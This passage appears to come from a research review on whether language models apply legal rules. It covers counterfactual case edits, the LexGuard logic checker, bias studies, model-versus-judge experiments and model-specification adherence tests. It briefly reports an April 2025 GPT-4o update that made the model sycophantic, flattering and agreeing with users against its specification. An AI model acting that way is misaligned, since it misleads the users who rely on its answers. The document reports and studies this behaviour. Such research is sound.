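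For the edits that should change the answer, the researchers built 8,000 pairs of Chinese criminal cases from templates covering bribery, drug offences, traffic accidents and other cases. Each pair comes with the statutes that apply before and after the edit. The cases average 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 in the larger set of real cases they also used. In one pair, the edits add an intermediary to a bribery case, a benefit in return for the bribe, and the defendant's surrender. The correct list of statutes then gains Article 67, which covers surrender and confession, so the answer counts as changed even though the defendant is guilty of the same crime as before.

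The researchers tested GPT-5.2 alone, with two kinds of improved prompt, and as part of LexGuard, a system that adds a formal logic checker.

| System | Overall score | Change alignment | Statute correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.7235 | 0.7434 | 0.6911 |
| GPT-5.2 told to reason in steps | 0.7341 | 0.7503 | 0.7076 |
| GPT-5.2 shown worked examples | 0.7360 | 0.7359 | 0.7361 |
| GPT-5.2 in LexGuard | 0.8101 | 0.8353 | 0.7702 |

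LexGuard did best on all three measures, but it is less clear what the last two columns measure. The paper's appendix defines change alignment as the average match with the correct statutes on label-changing edits, which is stricter than the formula because a wrong change earns little or no credit. The third column may be the average score on edits that leave the law unchanged, rather than statute correctness. That would explain why the overall score equals 0.62 times the second column plus 0.38 times the third for the three versions without the checker, and nearly does for LexGuard, since such edits make up about 40% of the cases in the paper's breakdown of LexGuard's results. Only the alignment column would then isolate the label-changing edits.

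That breakdown covers at most 296 of the 8,000 pairs. It includes 24 edits to the defendant's mental state or role, the category of the pipe example. LexGuard's score for matching specific offences was lowest in this category, at 51.2%, compared with 80.9% for edits to what the defendant did. With so few cases, the figure is rough, but it suggests that the switch from intent to negligence is among the harder edits.

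In another experiment, the systems had to choose among groups of similar statutes. When at least one statute in the group applied, GPT-5.2 on its own picked exactly the right ones in 58.57% of cases and LexGuard did so in 88.71%. GPT-5.2 mostly erred by leaving out a statute that applied. Different samples may explain part of the gap, because the percentages fit 229 of 391 cases for GPT-5.2 and 55 of 62 for LexGuard. LexGuard found none of the applicable articles in eight cases about smuggling and safety accidents. Both systems often gave wrong answers when the researchers inserted text meant to manipulate them, though LexGuard was somewhat more resistant.

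### A formal check on the verdict

LexGuard separates finding the facts from applying the law. With help from a language model, the researchers wrote each statute as a logical rule that gives a penalty range if a case meets the conditions of the article and of one of its clauses. Two copies of the model read the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer, and each lists facts and statutes that might apply. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares the facts with each statute's conditions and discards the statutes whose conditions aren't met. If the statements conflict, Z3 identifies the ones responsible and the models revise them.

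An earlier paper by the same group, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, works through the case of a man named Gong, who sold two grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. Z3 tries the clauses of the drug-trafficking article from the most severe to the least:

1. A large quantity or severe circumstances: 15 years, life or death.
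2. Between 10 and 50 grams: seven years or more.
3. A smaller quantity with serious circumstances: three to seven years.
4. A smaller quantity without them: up to three years.

Only the fourth clause fits. The system proposed two years in prison, while the court had imposed one year and two months. If a tester changed the quantity to 12 grams, the second clause would apply. Changing Gong's gender would not affect which clause applies, because no clause has a field for gender.

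The logical check therefore handles both kinds of edit correctly by design, as long as its rules and facts are right. But a language model must extract the facts, and the 2026 paper's walk-through of Gong's case shows how this can go wrong. In the printed case text, the police arrest Gong, he confesses, and his record consists of administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. But the extracted facts include a voluntary surrender and an earlier criminal sentence, and Z3 then accepts the article on repeat offenders.

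The improvement from 0.72 to 0.81 comes from the whole system, as it did when a Prolog program calculated taxes for GPT-4o, so it does not show that GPT-5.2 became better at following rules. Much of the improvement does seem to come from the Z3 check. On real cases, removing Z3 and keeping the rest lowered the F1 score for specific offences from 79.0 to 61.0, below the 69.9 that the model achieved alone. The prosecutor and defence lawyer apparently introduced errors that Z3 had been filtering out.

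The method takes about 107 seconds per case and is cheap, at about eight US cents. But it covers only statutes, and it treats each condition as either met or not met. A language model would have to judge whether force was "reasonable", and Z3 could not check that judgment.

### Details that should not affect the answer

Two studies from 2025 examined edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked them to choose the right charge from four similar ones. The researchers then added a sentence to each case. The table shows the accuracy of three of the five models on one of the two datasets. Farui is a Chinese model specialised in law.

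| Added to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Farui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.1% | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| The weather was fine | 66.9% | 69.2% | 84.6% |
| It was a dark night, ideal for murder | 66.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| The defendant once committed one of the similar crimes | 66.0% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| A school pupil thinks it was one of the similar crimes | 54.7% | 42.3% | 74.3% |
| The text of the correct provision | 79.8% | 83.4% | 88.8% |

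Mentioning the weather hardly changed accuracy, but a child's opinion about the charge lowered it by at least ten points for each of these three models and by six to ten for the other two. Opinions attributed to lawyers and judges lowered accuracy further, in Farui's case to between 55% and 66%. A model that compared the facts with the elements of each crime would not need these opinions. The last row suggests that one reason the models used them is that they often did not recall the law well enough. A model that cannot reliably recall the rule may rely on hints in the prompt.

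These accuracy figures may not reflect changes in individual answers, because an answer that goes from wrong to right cancels out one that goes from right to wrong. GPT-3.5 could have changed its answer in many of the fine-weather cases and still scored about 67%.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 attributes of the case, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's religion and whether the trial was broadcast online. The attributes have 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 versions. They left out crimes where an attribute matters in law, as the defendant's occupation does in a bribery case. They asked 16 models for a prison term in months, without giving them the statute.

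Fifteen of the models were tested at the setting that makes answers least random. In the median model, changing an attribute changed the output in 17% of judgments. The figure ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B. Some of this is noise, because models can give different answers to identical prompts even at this setting.

To separate bias from noise, Hu and colleagues estimated the average effect of each attribute across versions of the same judgment. They made 96 comparisons per model, of which about ten should look significant by chance at the threshold they used. The 15 models had between 12 and 39 significant results, and for 14 of them the number was too high to be chance. Most of the effects were small. GLM 4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's, which is less than two months on a five-year term, while GLM 4 Flash gave women sentences about 6% longer.

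The level of the court was one of the most influential attributes. GLM 4 gave sentences about 7% longer when a high court heard the case than when a primary court did, although the crime was the same. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so it makes sense to use the court's level to forecast a sentence, but not to decide one under the sentencing law. This looks like outcome mimicry, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GLM 4 also gave sentences about 7% longer when the judge had no savings, and Chinese judgments do not record judges' savings.

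The models also predicted sentences poorly, with an average error of more than five years, so these results show how irrelevant details influence models that had not mastered the task.

### Emotional stories under a stated rule

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no effect of irrelevant text. They tested eight models on nine invented decisions about loans, emergency triage and university grade appeals. Every prompt stated the rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant needs a credit score of at least 680 and has 672, so the model should refuse. Chun and Elkins wrote three further kinds of prompt:

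- An emotional version adds a story of hardship and danger.
- A neutral version adds a passage of similar length about, for example, a botanical garden.
- An evidence version raises the credit score to 700, so the model should approve.

Across all the models, the rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), about equally often in each direction.

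The models were right in 82.2% of cases in the evidence version, which rules out the explanation that they never change their answers. Most of the errors came from two grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough. On the loan and triage cases that the researchers list separately, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time.

The original prompts told the models to ignore the story, which makes the result less surprising. But when Chun and Elkins removed this instruction, the effect was still only +1.0 points. In the hardest version, they also removed the rules that declared such stories inadmissible and placed the story among the facts. The effect was then +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They call this practically negligible because it is below their three-point limit, but the interval extends well beyond that limit, so a modest effect is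 possible. In five additional immigration scenarios, the average effect was +0.8 points, though it was +6.1 for Llama-3-8B.

### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

| | *J&H* | *LLMs on Trial* | Chun and Elkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | From memory in most tests | From memory | In the prompt |
| Edit | Weather, opinions, past crimes | Attributes of people and proceedings | Emotional stories |
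| Models | GPT-3.5 and others up to 2024 | January 2024 to January 2025 | Mostly newer, including GPT-5 Mini |
| Answer | One of four charges | Months in prison | One of two decisions |

The type of answer probably explains a good deal of the difference. *LLMs on Trial* counts a model as inconsistent if it changes a sentence from 60 months to 58. A similarly small shift would not change a loan decision when the applicant's score is clearly below the limit. Sentencing law also lets judges choose within a range, so an irrelevant attribute can influence the sentence without the model breaking any explicit condition. When Chun and Elkins tried an academic case that required a judgment about "substantial progress", the emotional story shifted decisions by 8.2 points, but the interval (−1.5 to +17.9) was too wide to establish an effect.

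Stating the rule also seems to help some models. In *J&H*, adding facts typical of a similar crime, worded as in that crime's legal provision, cut Llama 3's accuracy by 37% of its original value. When the researchers also supplied the legal provision closest to the facts, the drop was 13%. But Farui's drop hardly changed, from 12.1% to 11.5%. Chun and Elkins also tested unusual limits, such as a credit score of 723, that models could not have memorised. The three models they used got every decision right, with or without the emotional story.

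The use of newer models is less likely to be the main reason. Chun and Elkins included two older, small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which shifted by 0.0 and −2.6 points in the main experiment. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, had 26 significant biases in *LLMs on Trial*. In that study, later models were no less biased than earlier ones, but their release dates span only a year.

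The kind of edit matters too. Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to contain no information about the deciding facts, much like the weather in *J&H*, and models mostly kept their verdicts when such text was added. Models often followed an opinion about the charge or the level of the court, which the law makes irrelevant but which can help to predict what a court decided. Rerunning *LLMs on Trial* with a current model and the sentencing law in the prompt would show how much of the bias remains.

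### Changing whether the charge holds, or which rule applies

Two studies from late 2026 focus on edits that should change the verdict. Both used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models at the time.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one version establish the charge, while the other version changes one decisive condition so that the charge no longer holds, for example by having the defendant act in self-defence. The model outputs yes or no for the charge, and the researchers count false guilty and false not-guilty verdicts separately, so a model that always outputs yes would have a false-guilty rate of 100%.

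The researchers took pairs in which Qwen3-8B said yes to both versions and tried to correct the error by altering the model's internal activations. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions in pairs that the model had judged correctly. Adding this difference, fitted to each case, could reverse about 71% to 83% of the false guilty verdicts, depending on the type of condition and the method. But this also weakened the model's correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. Such a correction has to be tested on both versions, because making a model more reluctant to convict would also reduce false guilty verdicts.

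Wang and colleagues also made four versions of cases from other collections: the full facts, a shortened account with enough facts to support the charge, a shortened account without the decisive facts, and a bare accusation. A model that rejects the charge whenever the text is short would get the second version wrong. Deletion experiments such as those of An and colleagues do not rule out this shortcut.

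*Cited but Not Consulted* keeps the facts the same and changes the rule in the question. For example, it asks whether the state violated Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life), then asks the same about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). This swap changed the verdict in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model. Merely rewording the question changed it in 13.8% to 23.3%, so some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the article.

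A state may have violated both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. The researchers therefore also selected cases where the court's record supports exactly one of the two answers, so that a model following the rule would have to change its verdict.

Another of the study's tests resembles Arvin's, in which a model matches a passage from a US opinion to one of five holdings. When the researchers replaced the cited precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their answer in at most 21.7% of cases. The researchers treat this as a sign that the answer depends little on the precedent the model names. But the edit was label-preserving. The passage and the five options stayed the same, so the correct holding did too, and a model passed by keeping its answer.

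## Experiments that put models and judges on the same case

Altering a case shows how a model reacts to the change, but not how a judge would. Two studies from the University of Chicago compare the two by giving a model cases that other researchers had already put to US federal judges. In both, the model followed the law more closely than the judges did. This complicates judgment prediction, which treats judges' decisions as the right answer.

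### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

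Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of these judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and not to the defendant's charm, as law students had in the same experiment. Because charm is legally irrelevant, GPT-4o passed a label-preserving test that the judges failed.

The precedent is harder to interpret. Spamann and Kloehn describe it as weak, and a judge may lawfully give a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o's strong response may have been excessive. The experiment also had only 16 judges on each side of a comparison. With a sample that small, the standard error of the difference between two percentages near 50% is about 18 points, so the precedent could have shifted the judges' verdicts by 20 points or more without the experiment reliably detecting it.

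Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges. According to their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, they told it in one prompt to take sympathy into account and in another to predict how a panel of judges would rule. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The second prompt was a judgment prediction task, and GPT-4o did it badly because it kept applying the law. They infer that formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture", but a few failed prompts can't show that, and further training might have changed the behaviour easily.

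### Which state's law applies

The second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by the same two researchers, uses a case about a car accident. Klerman and Spamann had given the case to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide it, in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022). The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim, which mattered because Kansas capped the damages.

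Wyoming's rule is that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is usually the parties' home state if they share one. Moving the case from a Wyoming court to a South Dakota court therefore changes the right answer without changing the accident, which makes this a changed-rule test. Each judge decided only one version, so the test applies to the judges as a group.

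The last two columns of the table show how two simple habits would do.

| Court | Accident in | Parties live in | Correct law | Always the place of the accident | Always full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Right | Wrong |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Right | Right |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | Wrong | Right |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | Wrong | Wrong |

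GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, although some other models made mistakes. The judges were right 52% of the time. Following either habit in the table would give a score of 50%, so the judges as a group did hardly better than people who ignored the court's location.

Both habits seem to have played a part. In a summary that Lutzi published in 2023, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. In their 2021 draft, they report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, but this time it had no detectable effect.

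It is unclear how much better the judges did under the rule. The EBSCO database's summary of Klerman and Spamann gives about 77% correct under the rule and less than 50% under the standard. If the two groups were the same size, an overall figure of 52% would mean 27% correct under the standard. With about 30 judges in each group, a gap of 50 points would almost certainly not be due to chance. But *Silicon Formalism* reports that the difference was not statistically significant, and Klerman and Spamann call the evidence for it weak at best. The 77% may therefore cover only some of the judges.

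GPT-5's training data may have included a discussion of the case, since Klerman and Spamann published their article years before the model came out. Rerunning the experiment with a different pair of states and an invented standard would show whether that helped GPT-5 get a perfect score.

### If courts followed the law half the time

Suppose a dataset contained 1,000 accident cases like this one, and the courts had followed the law in 52% of them. A model that applied the law perfectly would match only 52% of the outcome labels. The invented figures in the table show how a model that mimics the courts could match more labels by always choosing the law of the place of the accident.

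| Cases | Courts that chose the place of the accident | Matches for a perfect rule-applier | Matches for the mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 under the rule | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 500 under the standard | 360 | 140 | 360 |
| All 1,000 | 740 | 520 (52%) | 740 (74%) |

The mimic's accuracy is 22 points higher than the other model's, although it gets the law wrong in every case under the standard.

Labels like these could hardly measure rule-following at all. If courts follow the law in a share p of two-outcome cases, and a model gets the law right in a share q, with errors unrelated to the courts', then the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

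Agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.52, this comes to 0.48 + 0.04q. A model that always got the law wrong would match 48% of the labels, and one that always got it right would match 52%. If p were 0.95, the range would be 5% to 95%, and accuracy would be informative.

The 52% is not an estimate of p for real courts, though. It comes from 61 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 65%, and from a single legal question on which a rule and a standard pointed to different states. Many disputes involve no such conflict. Federal judges usually have clerks who research technical points like this one, and the judges know a higher court may reverse them, whereas those in the experiment faced no appeal or public scrutiny. On the other hand, parties often settle when the law is clear, so the cases that produce judgments may be harder than average.

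### Real decisions and the judge who makes them

Records of real cases show some of the same tendencies. Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, examined a comprehensive database of vehicle accident cases and found some evidence that both state and federal courts favoured plaintiffs when choosing which law to apply. State courts also showed signs of favouring residents of their own state. But the courts heard different cases, and those differences may explain part of the pattern.

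For *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano, a law professor at Nîmes, collected 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. He trained specialist models, each on the past rulings of a single judge, and compared them with a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by many judges. The best specialists reached an F1 of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the general model, and they did not transfer well to other judges.

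Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism. The result is good evidence that a judge's identity helps to predict the outcome, but comparing the best specialists with one general model favours the specialists, because some judges are easy to predict. The courts chose the mother in 67.3% of the rulings. If a judge did so in nine cases out of ten, a model could be right 90% of the time by always predicting the mother.

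Judges also work in different places. In Paris, 16.3% of rulings favoured the father, compared with 29.6% in Agen, a smaller court in the south-west. A specialist model may therefore have learned something about local families. It may also have learned how its judge describes them, because a language model extracted the facts from the judgments themselves.

Even if the judges account for the whole difference, that doesn't show that any of them broke the law. Zambrano chose child residence because the French Civil Code gives judges so much discretion over it. The code lists considerations, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, without saying how much each one counts, so two judges could weigh them differently and both be within the law. In the accident case, by contrast, the researchers could say which answer was wrong.

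Both situations cause the same problem for a dataset. If outcomes vary with the judge, anything in the text that reveals the judge, such as the court's name or a favourite phrase, can help predict the outcome. A model could improve its score by learning which judges tend to favour fathers, even though no legal rule makes that relevant.

### Whether judges are right to depart from the rule

Posner does not conclude that the models are better judges. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are as formalistic as the models and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experience improves judging, and experienced judges depart from strict law more than students do, some of those departures may reflect good judgment. For example, a judge may see that a rule would produce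 a result its makers never intended.

This defence fits the war crimes case better than the accident case. Judges who go easier on a sympathetic defendant might be showing mercy, but Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy influenced the judges in the accident case. Some judges may have thought it unfair to cap an injured person's damages, but that can't explain why judges applied the old rule in a state that had replaced it. Those decisions look more like habit or mistakes. Posner himself said that the judges in this experiment occasionally made factual or legal errors.

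Another defence is that many apparent departures from the law are lawful. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure as an error but concedes that judges applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives them. Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, warns of "discretion flattening", in which AI narrows the range of lawful decisions without being wrong in any single case. If a statute lets judges reduce a sentence for good cause, a model that never does so is not following the whole rule.

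Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and models handle conflicts between a rule and a fair result. Laypeople, legal professionals and three models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, made about 50,000 decisions on six short scenarios. The people balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so prompting worked a little better here than it had for Posner and Saran.

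That result is evidence against the idea that the models are formalists by nature. They strictly applied whichever criterion the prompt gave them. This is roughly what a model must do to pass a changed-rule test, though it would frustrate anyone who wanted the two criteria weighed together but didn't say how.

*JusticeAxis* (2026) scores models on two kinds of error, applying a rule too rigidly and using discretion without a legal basis. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 128 cases.

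| System | Right | Too rigid | Discretion without a basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

The small open model mostly erred by improvising. Letting it search legal sources nearly eliminated those errors but slightly increased the number that came from being too strict. GPT-5.6 made only eight errors, seven of them from being too strict. The stronger systems therefore lean towards strictness, as Posner would expect, though the best one rarely erred this way.

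### Unstable answers

A model that follows the law should also give the same answer when a question is worded slightly differently. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models fail this requirement when lawyers use them to interpret contracts and statutes. They re-examined published experiments, including some by supporters of this use, and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often in ways that would change who won. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions.

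Their second objection is that even a perfectly stable answer might measure the wrong thing. A careful survey of people who eat breakfast cereal could produce a consistent figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would be worthless. Posner makes a related point about the models' formalism. The models learned law from judicial opinions, which present each decision as following from the rules, whatever actually influenced the judge. On this view, a model that reasons like a formalist may be imitating how judges write.

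GPT-5's result still counts despite these criticisms, because the accident case had an answer that the researchers could derive from the law, and GPT-5 changed its answer when the law changed. Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. But a contested phrase in an insurance policy raises a different kind of question, and GPT-5's perfect record on the accident case is little evidence of how well it would answer one.

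*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on real disputes that had divided the judges. GPT-4o's answers matched the court's decision 53.9% of the time, and the paper argues that a good model should score only slightly above 50% on such cases. GPT-4o's answers matched Claude 3.5's 79.3% of the time. Similar training data could explain that, so agreement between models is not good evidence that their answers are legally correct.

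## What judgment data could offer research on specification adherence

A statute sets out how courts should decide cases, much as a specification sets out how an AI model should behave. But a model trained to predict judgments learns from verdicts rather than the statute, and verdicts are an imperfect record of what the law requires. Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem, because assistants learn largely from ratings of their answers by people or other models. Where the verdicts or ratings depart from the written rule, a model that has learned them well will depart from it too.

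OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter users and agree with them (Ahmed, Klyman et al., *SpecEval*, 2025). This went against OpenAI's own specification. OpenAI blamed the weight it had given to different kinds of feedback.

The comparison with statutes fits some specifications better than others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating judgment and values that it can apply in context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's specification as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. An instruction to answer only in haiku works like a statute with a plain condition, while "act with care" is closer to a legal standard such as "reasonable". Ratings are also less final than verdicts,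 because a developer who notices a wrong rating can discard it before training on it, while a wrong verdict still binds the parties.

### What the legal alignment proposals would use

Two works from 2026 propose using law in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways to do this. Developers could design systems to comply with the law, so that an AI agent trading shares would not engage in insider trading. They could apply lawyers' methods of interpretation to specifications. Or they could borrow legal arrangements, such as the duty to act loyally in someone else's interests.

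Borrowing methods of interpretation is the idea most relevant to judgment data. Kolt and colleagues point out that specifications explain a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, whereas courts have worked out the meaning of legal rules through many real disputes. They cite an experiment that applied canons of interpretation, lawyers' conventions for reading ambiguous texts, to the principles in an AI constitution.

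They also note that most legal tests of AI systems measure how well a system performs legal tasks, not whether it complies with the law or its specification while doing other tasks. They would like to see tests of whether an agent that writes advertisements avoids fraudulent claims, for example, and whether a system can identify the legally relevant facts. Their plan treats case law as text for developers to train on or for systems to search. The evaluation methods in their overview include benchmarks, expert review and analysis of real-world data, but not scoring models against recorded verdicts.

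Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models to judges. A judge extends the pattern of earlier precedents to a new case, and a language model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. In both cases the past may support several answers, and choosing between them requires something else, such as a principle. Caputo pairs Ronald Dworkin's theory of interpreting law in the light of principles with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model against a written list of principles. The paper pairs Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with methods that guide a model by a collection of decided examples.

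Caputo's argument is theoretical and treats cases as examples to reason from rather than as outcome labels. A label such as "violation" leaves out the court's reasons, which help later judges work out which facts in a precedent mattered. If the analogy is sound, it supports using whole judgments more than using the outcome labels in most existing datasets.

### How developers and researchers measure adherence

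*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers around the world have begun to publish specifications. Several tests now check whether models follow them.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, a set of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to answer everything with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Only an answer of one haiku counts as compliant. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short rubric. The answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

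GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Each figure has a standard error of between one and two percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish the last two models. The test also averages fewer than three conversations per clause, so a score for a single clause would mean little. Guo and Wolfe describe the results as low-resolution and note that the conversations are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

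Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies on 2,360 prompts. Their main measure is whether a model follows its developer's specification, as judged by a model from the same developer. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. For Google, they used the rules of Sparrow, an older chatbot. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

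A model that misreads a rule could pass this test by approving its own mistake. Ahmed and colleagues got similar scores when they averaged the verdicts of judge models from all three companies, which is some reassurance. But judges from different companies can share a misreading. One clause of OpenAI's specification tells the model to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In one example, the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the clause's wording at the expense of its purpose.

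*Constitutional Adherence*, an online summary, describes Anthropic's automated audit. An investigator model receives 40 areas where the constitution's guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do. It constructs scenarios that force the tested model to choose between the two, and each conversation gets a score from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. This is a good design for telling rule-following from a shortcut, because a model can't score well just by being generally pleasant. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

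Chan warns that even accurate figures of this kind can be hard to interpret, and that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may not be meaningful. Those three percentage points could be slightly long refusals or serious harm, and an overall percentage doesn't distinguish them.

### What court records contain that these tests lack

Courts have applied some written rules for decades. OpenAI published its first Model Spec only in 2024, so few of its clauses can have built up a long public record of difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same conclusion. Such examples don't show which consideration should take priority when considerations conflict.

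Courts also often give reasons for each legal element. A tribunal that rejects a claim may explain that the employer did owe the money but that the employee filed too late. In OpenAI's test, the grader gives a rationale with its score, but the rubric covers only the crux of the conversation, and the published result is either compliant or non-compliant. To find out which part of a clause a model tends to overlook, a researcher would have to infer it from the grader's comments.

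Dissents and appeals help identify cases in which the official answer is doubtful. When a court splits three to two and the minority publishes its opinion, readers can see that the case was close and why. Taking the median of five grades hides this kind of disagreement, because an answer graded 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2 passes just like one graded 6 all five times.

Guo and Wolfe have a procedure that resembles an appeal. People label sample answers as compliant or not, and if the grader's result differs, the researchers check whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. This improves the test, but an appeal court also explains the rule to everyone who must follow it afterwards. A published ruling on the CPR example could have settled whether the disclaimer matters more than the instructions.

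### A test set built from court cases

Researchers could use these features of court records to build a better test of rule-following. Suppose a law lets employees recover unpaid wages if the employer owed the money and the employee filed a claim within 90 days. Employees with lawyers usually file on time, so having a lawyer correlates with winning even though the law doesn't mention it. The table shows what a test set for this rule would contain.

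| Part of the test set | In the wage example |
|---|---|
| Facts from before the decision | The employee's claim and the employer's reply |
| The text of the rule | The two conditions, as they stood when the claim arose |
| A label for each legal element | Wages owed: yes; filed in time: no |
| Paired edits | Filing date moved from day 80 to day 100; employee's name changed |
| Cases before and after an amendment | Claims under the 90-day limit and under a later 180-day limit |
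| Cases where cue and rule disagree | An employee with a lawyer who filed late; one without a lawyer who filed on time |

Using documents from before the decision prevents leakage. But if an employee says she worked 40 extra hours and her employer says she worked none, no one can tell from these documents whether the employer owed her money. The tester could add the tribunal's finding in neutral words, such as "the employee worked 40 extra hours", and leave out its reasoning and decision.

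Lawyers could take the label for each element from the tribunal's reasons, and mark it as unknown where the tribunal didn't decide the point. For example, a tribunal that rejects a wage claim as late may never consider whether the employer owed the wages. Labelling that element "no" would repeat the mistake in the Strasbourg data, where researchers counted inadmissible applications as non-violations.

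Such a test set would not have to be huge. Ten rules with four elements each, and 25 cases per element, would require 1,000 cases, or 3,000 texts if each case also had one label-preserving and one label-changing edit. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each case, the work would take 500 hours. Twenty-five cases per element are enough to show that a model ignores an element altogether, but not to distinguish 90% accuracy from 95%.

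Existing datasets contain some of what this research needs. The Strasbourg notices predate the rulings, AR-Bench includes the text of the articles, and LJPIV has edited cases with labels for the stages of a criminal verdict. But a researcher couldn't simply combine them, because they cover different courts and rules.

### Two models with the same score

Cases where the cue and the rule disagree are worth collecting separately because overall accuracy can completely hide how a model handles them. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 wage cases, the deadline (the rule) and the presence of a lawyer (the cue) point to the same answer, and the tribunal gives that answer. In the other 100, they point to opposite answers, and the tribunal follows the deadline in 50 and sides with the party the cue favours in 50. A model that used only the deadline and a model that used only the cue would both be 95% accurate.

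| Cases | Number | Matches for a model that follows the rule | Matches for a model that follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and cue agree | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| They disagree; tribunal follows the rule | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| They disagree; tribunal follows the cue | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

Both models score 95% against the verdicts. In the 100 cases of disagreement, the rule-follower scores 100% against the rule and the cue-follower scores 0%.

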